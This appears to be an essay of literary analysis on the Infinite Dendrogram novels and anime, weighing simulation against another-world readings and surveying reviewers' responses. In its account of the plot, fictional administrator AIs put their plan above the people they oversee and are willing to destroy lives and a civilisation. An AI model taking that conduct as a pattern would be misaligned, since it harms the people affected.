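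The administrators can be seen as caretakers, but in November 2044 they chose the plan over the people of northern Altar. They maintain the environment, imprison criminals and welcome newcomers, and Cheshire is friendly to Ray. They have also kept the world going for some 2,000 years, during which the tians have built kingdoms and raised families. Their care may resemble a farmer's care for livestock, in which the farm comes first when its interests conflict with the animals'.

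The Incarnations are certainly conquerors, if the wiki's history is accurate, but they have shown little interest in ruling, so conquest does not explain what they want. Tian kings and nobles govern the countries, and most tians seem not to know that the Incarnations won. Conquerors who wanted land or glory would probably have made sure that everyone knew.

The idea that they serve an older duty explains this better. Each began as somebody's Embryo, and an Embryo forms around its Master's wishes and character. The twins care only about their purpose, and even Red King, who has more of a personality, is devoted to his responsibilities. The control AIs may be carrying out a task for people who died before they reached this world, but nobody has established whether those people gave them the task or the Embryos chose it themselves. A duty to the dead would not excuse destroying a civilisation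 that had never agreed to it.

Whichever explanation is right, the tians cannot count on the administrators to preserve their world once it has served its purpose. As Humpty watches the orbs rise and disappear in the Cistern, the narration compares them to shadows and bubbles, which all end sooner or later. It adds that Infinite Dendrogram may be no different "at its core."

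## Simulation or another world: the clues, the anime and the reviewers

If the Incarnations found a civilisation already living in this world, they did not build the world, and the game's maker is selling trips to a place that existed long before the game. Players do not know that history and have only the game's oddities as clues. In most stories about virtual-reality games, readers are expected to accept such oddities without comment. According to TV Tropes, Kaidou's characters call some of them abnormal or even impossible, and take them as signs that something strange is going on.

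### What the oddities show

The headset is far too good for 2043, yet someone without a job can afford it. At Beneath the Tangles, Annalyn was suspicious from the start because Kaidou never explains the technology that makes it work so well. Hodgson, the English translator, told Cho that people in the story are suspicious too, and that conspiracy theorists credit a secret society or aliens. If the fan wiki is right about where the administrators came from, the alien theory is close to the truth.

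If Infinite Dendrogram is a simulation, minds as capable as the control AIs might have designed the headset, and they would sell it cheaply because they want as many players as possible. Connecting a player's senses to another world would be just as far beyond the engineers of 2043 as simulating one. The headset is therefore good evidence that no ordinary company made it, but it is little help in deciding whether the game is a simulation or another world.

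The single server is a better clue. Online games usually divide their players among several copies of the world, because one machine cannot handle every player. *Infinite Dendrogram* puts everyone in the same copy, and according to TV Tropes it never slows down or goes offline. A computer could perhaps manage this, but it would also have to simulate the tians, the crops and the insects in places that no player visits. If the world were real, no computer would have to run it, and everyone would share it because there is only one.

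Cheshire's repair work supports the same reading. When Shu learns that an assassin has killed Ray, he destroys the forest where the assassin is hiding. In the third episode of the anime, Ray and Nemesis come across Cheshire repairing the area. Someone running a simulation could restore the forest remotely from a saved copy. Cheshire goes there in person, though he may simply prefer to.

Both theories need to explain how Ray's brain keeps up with a world where time runs three times as fast. The difference in time seems to favour a computer, since a program can run at that speed, but speeding up a program does not speed up a human brain. The game apparently has some way to speed up his thoughts, because TV Tropes mentions that a character with high agility perceives time differently in battle.

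Over longer periods, the same ratio is harder to reconcile with the simulation theory. The fan wiki counts 2,000 or so years since the Incarnations arrived, which at the present rate would have taken about 667 years on Earth. That puts the arrival in the late fourteenth century, long before computers existed. TV Tropes also mentions a dragon, Drag-Flare, who was alive before even the "pre-ancient" civilisations. The theory could still be true if the simulation ran much faster before players joined, or if its makers wrote the history and everyone's memories of it just before the launch, but either explanation adds an assumption.

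When a Master logs out and vanishes, tians believe the Master has been spirited away to another world, and TV Tropes notes that they find this perfectly normal. This is the weakest of the clues because it fits either theory. A game designer would want tians to hold some such belief so that logouts don't alarm them, and the belief is true whichever theory is right, because the Master really has gone somewhere tians cannot follow.

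The child born to a Master and a tian is harder to explain as game design. A designer who wanted families could have written a simple rule that gave married couples babies. Instead, a Master who logs out too early prevents the pregnancy for purely physical reasons. Either this world has real cells or somebody has simulated living things in extraordinary detail. Even if the world is simulated, a tian would be much more than a scripted character, so the child is evidence about the tians even though it doesn't show which theory is right.

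Other clues suggest a simulation. Players can switch off pain and turn the scenery into a cartoon, and an age filter stops Rook's Embryo, a succubus, from offering anything more than massages. These settings affect only Masters and their Embryos, though, and filtering what a visitor sees or feels does not make the world unreal. Levels and jobs are harder to explain this way, because tians have them too. But the *VRMMORPG* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes many Japanese fantasies in which status screens and character classes are part of how a real world works. In Kaidou's story, the administrators may have caused this, since they are said to have restructured the world for their plan.

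### The people looking for an answer

Rook has a family reason to investigate. After his parents died in a plane crash, he found a letter asking his father, a detective, to discover the mysteries of *Infinite Dendrogram*, so someone on Earth was worried enough to seek a detective's help. An investigator on Earth could try things that nobody in Altar can, such as looking for the server. A machine that held a hundred million players would need a building and a lot of electricity, and if nobody could find either, that would suggest the world isn't a simulation.

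Franklin has wondered the same thing. In the last episode of the anime, he and Ray seriously ask whether this is really a game. Christopher Farris, who reviewed the series for Anime News Network, was disappointed to learn that Franklin does not know either. Franklin's doubt makes his attack on Gideon worse, because he believes its people may be as real as he is.

The later novels keep the question open for a long time. Manga Bookshelf, reviewing the return to the main plot after a prequel, still asked whether this was a game or "some world pretending to be a game". It also said that the administrators were at odds and that some were willing to destroy people's lives to make players evolve. According to J-Novel Club, people still seeking the truth fight one another in the streets during the peace conference in volume 15.

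TV Tropes refers to evidence that the game transports players to another world inhabited by real people, but it also says that nobody really knows whether this is so. If the fan wiki's history is accurate, the control AIs cannot have created the world for the game. Somebody else might have simulated it before they arrived, but nothing in the story so far suggests such a person, so the world is more likely to be a real place.

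### What depends on it

If the world is real, the tians, including Milianne, are people who were born there, and whether a computer program can feel anything has no bearing on them. Ray's doubts about them in volume 1 would be misplaced. The sword he used to save Milianne might still be an artificial mind, since Embryos are partly made of information, and the twins who announce quests used to be a machine.

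The answer also changes what players have done. A player who destroys a village for fun may or may not have hurt anybody if the world is a simulation, but has killed the villagers if it is real. In that case, the company has sold the means to kill them to anyone with 10,000 yen. Not knowing would partly excuse the player, but not the administrators.

Permanent death would also mean something different in a simulation than in a real world. A Master comes back because only the avatar died, while the player's mind was safe at home. If tians were data, the administrators could presumably keep copies and restore Drag-Volt or Altar's king, so leaving them dead would be a choice. In a real world, the administrators may have no way to bring them back. Shutting down a simulation would end the tians' lives, whereas in a real world their lives might barely change once the Masters stopped coming.

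### What the anime left out

People who know only the anime have seen much less of this evidence. To fit five novels into thirteen episodes, the anime drops most of the characters' histories and most scenes from other points of view, and shortens many conversations. A member of J-Novel Club's forum pointed out that side stories make up half of volumes 4 and 5. Volume 3 has a similar structure, and Beneath the Tangles' *BtT Light Novel Club Chapter 17* (2020) treats its main story and its side stories as two separate parts. Many such chapters develop the main plot, so cutting them removes more than background detail.

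According to TV Tropes, the anime cut the evidence for another world, along with other material, and reduced the larger mystery to a few vague remarks by unseen watchers. As a result, the players can seem deadly serious about situations where nothing is at stake. In short companion videos released alongside the anime, the characters explained parts of the setting and their own motives. The English release left these videos out, so most English-speaking viewers had neither the cut scenes nor the explanations that replaced them.

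Some reviews support this. Comic Watch called the series bland and said it had "no weight". DoubleSama thought it was horrible and noted that it lacks the deadly stakes of *Sword Art Online*. BanjoTheBear (2020), in *Review & Discussion About*, understood that the tians were meant to be people and liked the setting and the fights, but still found it a "decidedly weak anime".

The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because other viewers saw the stakes immediately. Chiaki Mitama, reviewing the first episode for Anime Feminist, quoted Shu's warning that tians die for good and wrote that they, not the players, are in danger. Beneath the Tangles' *First Impression* (2020), written for readers of the novels, found hints in that episode about personhood and the nature of reality, though those readers knew what to look for. The anime shows that tians can die but gives a newcomer little reason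 to think they are more than clever software.

After reviewing two episodes, Farris thought the game amounted to a "real" place sold as a consumer product and was fascinated by the implications, which the anime had barely touched on. The second episode opens with a mysterious council planning to eliminate powerful tians, then leaves viewers to speculate. Farris found the story routine, and Ray pleasant but nearly without a personality.

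By the finale, Farris was enjoying the fights, in which Ray punches his own arm off and swings Nemesis with his teeth, and he called the ending reasonably satisfying. He was still annoyed by the question of whether the tians' world is another universe or a digital creation. He argued that the tians count as real either way, but that raising the question without even hinting at an answer made it look like bait for a sequel. At worst, he suspected that Kaidou had not worked out the answer.

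Hodgson's experience suggests otherwise. The translator told Cho in 2017 that the series was planned years in advance, and that an innocent-looking word or name could return later with a completely different meaning, so Hodgson needed to know later events to translate earlier ones properly. A translator has some interest in praising the books, but this is more a practical complaint than a compliment. The novels also had far more time than the anime to follow up on their hints. Even so, readers who wanted an answer had to wait at least ten more volumes after the point where the anime stopped, which is a fair reason for impatience.

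Ray's personality is thin partly because of what the anime leaves out. In the novels, he remembers how his brother Shu competed on crutches, with a broken leg that Ray was responsible for, and won a martial arts title by kicking an opponent in the head with that leg. The memory inspires Ray to use one of his own weaknesses as a weapon. According to TV Tropes, the anime omits both Ray's guilt and the kick, so he merely admires Shu for always winning.

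### The novels' critics and other game worlds

Yet Pallis had the same complaint about the novel. Ray thinks so constantly in hit points and armour classes that Pallis found him a "box-ticking, mechanics-obsessed cipher" who might as well be a non-player character himself. Pallis suspects that Kaidou did this by accident. The result is useful in a story about whether the other characters have minds, because it shows that someone who certainly has a mind can still talk like a machine.

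Rebecca Silverman, who gave volume 1 a B-minus at Anime News Network, liked the tians much more than the explanations of the rules. She praised how their deaths have lasting effects, since Altar's king isn't revived for the next group of players, and how quests grow out of what people do. But Kaidou repeats the explanations in almost every chapter, and Silverman thought readers could skip whole passages. She attributed the repetition to the story's origin as an online serial.

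Working from only the first volume, Silverman also guessed that the game might be a disguised social engineering experiment, and that the names from *Alice* might mean it was a kind of rabbit hole. Volume 11 shows that she was close, although the administrators' experiment is aimed at Embryos as much as at society.

Sean Gaffney enjoyed the same volume but had expected more of a twist. Gaffney found suggestions of a higher purpose, but mostly saw a hero exploring a new game, with good fights and endless bear puns. That describes volume 1 accurately. Kaidou spends a long time persuading readers that this is an ordinary game before giving them strong reasons to doubt it, so anyone who stops early will reasonably conclude that it is one.

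There seems to be no academic study of the series. The nearest thing is a single sentence in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, which places it after *Log Horizon* as a story about non-player characters with "the rights and suffering of persons". The series resembles *Log Horizon* more than *Sword Art Online*. The players in *Log Horizon* are stranded in a game world and have to work out laws for a society in which they come back to life after dying and the natives do not. Silverman thought *Log Horizon* strongly implied that this was a parallel world which players had accessed as a game, and that Kaidou differed by making the natives' humanity plain from the beginning. Annalyn also saw a likeness in the politics, though she found Kaidou's first volume less complex.

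The stranded players of *Log Horizon* have to live beside the natives and so need their cooperation, whereas Ray could sell his headset and never think about Altar again. Nobody can make Masters face what they have done there, so any law that protects tians depends on offenders wanting to come back.
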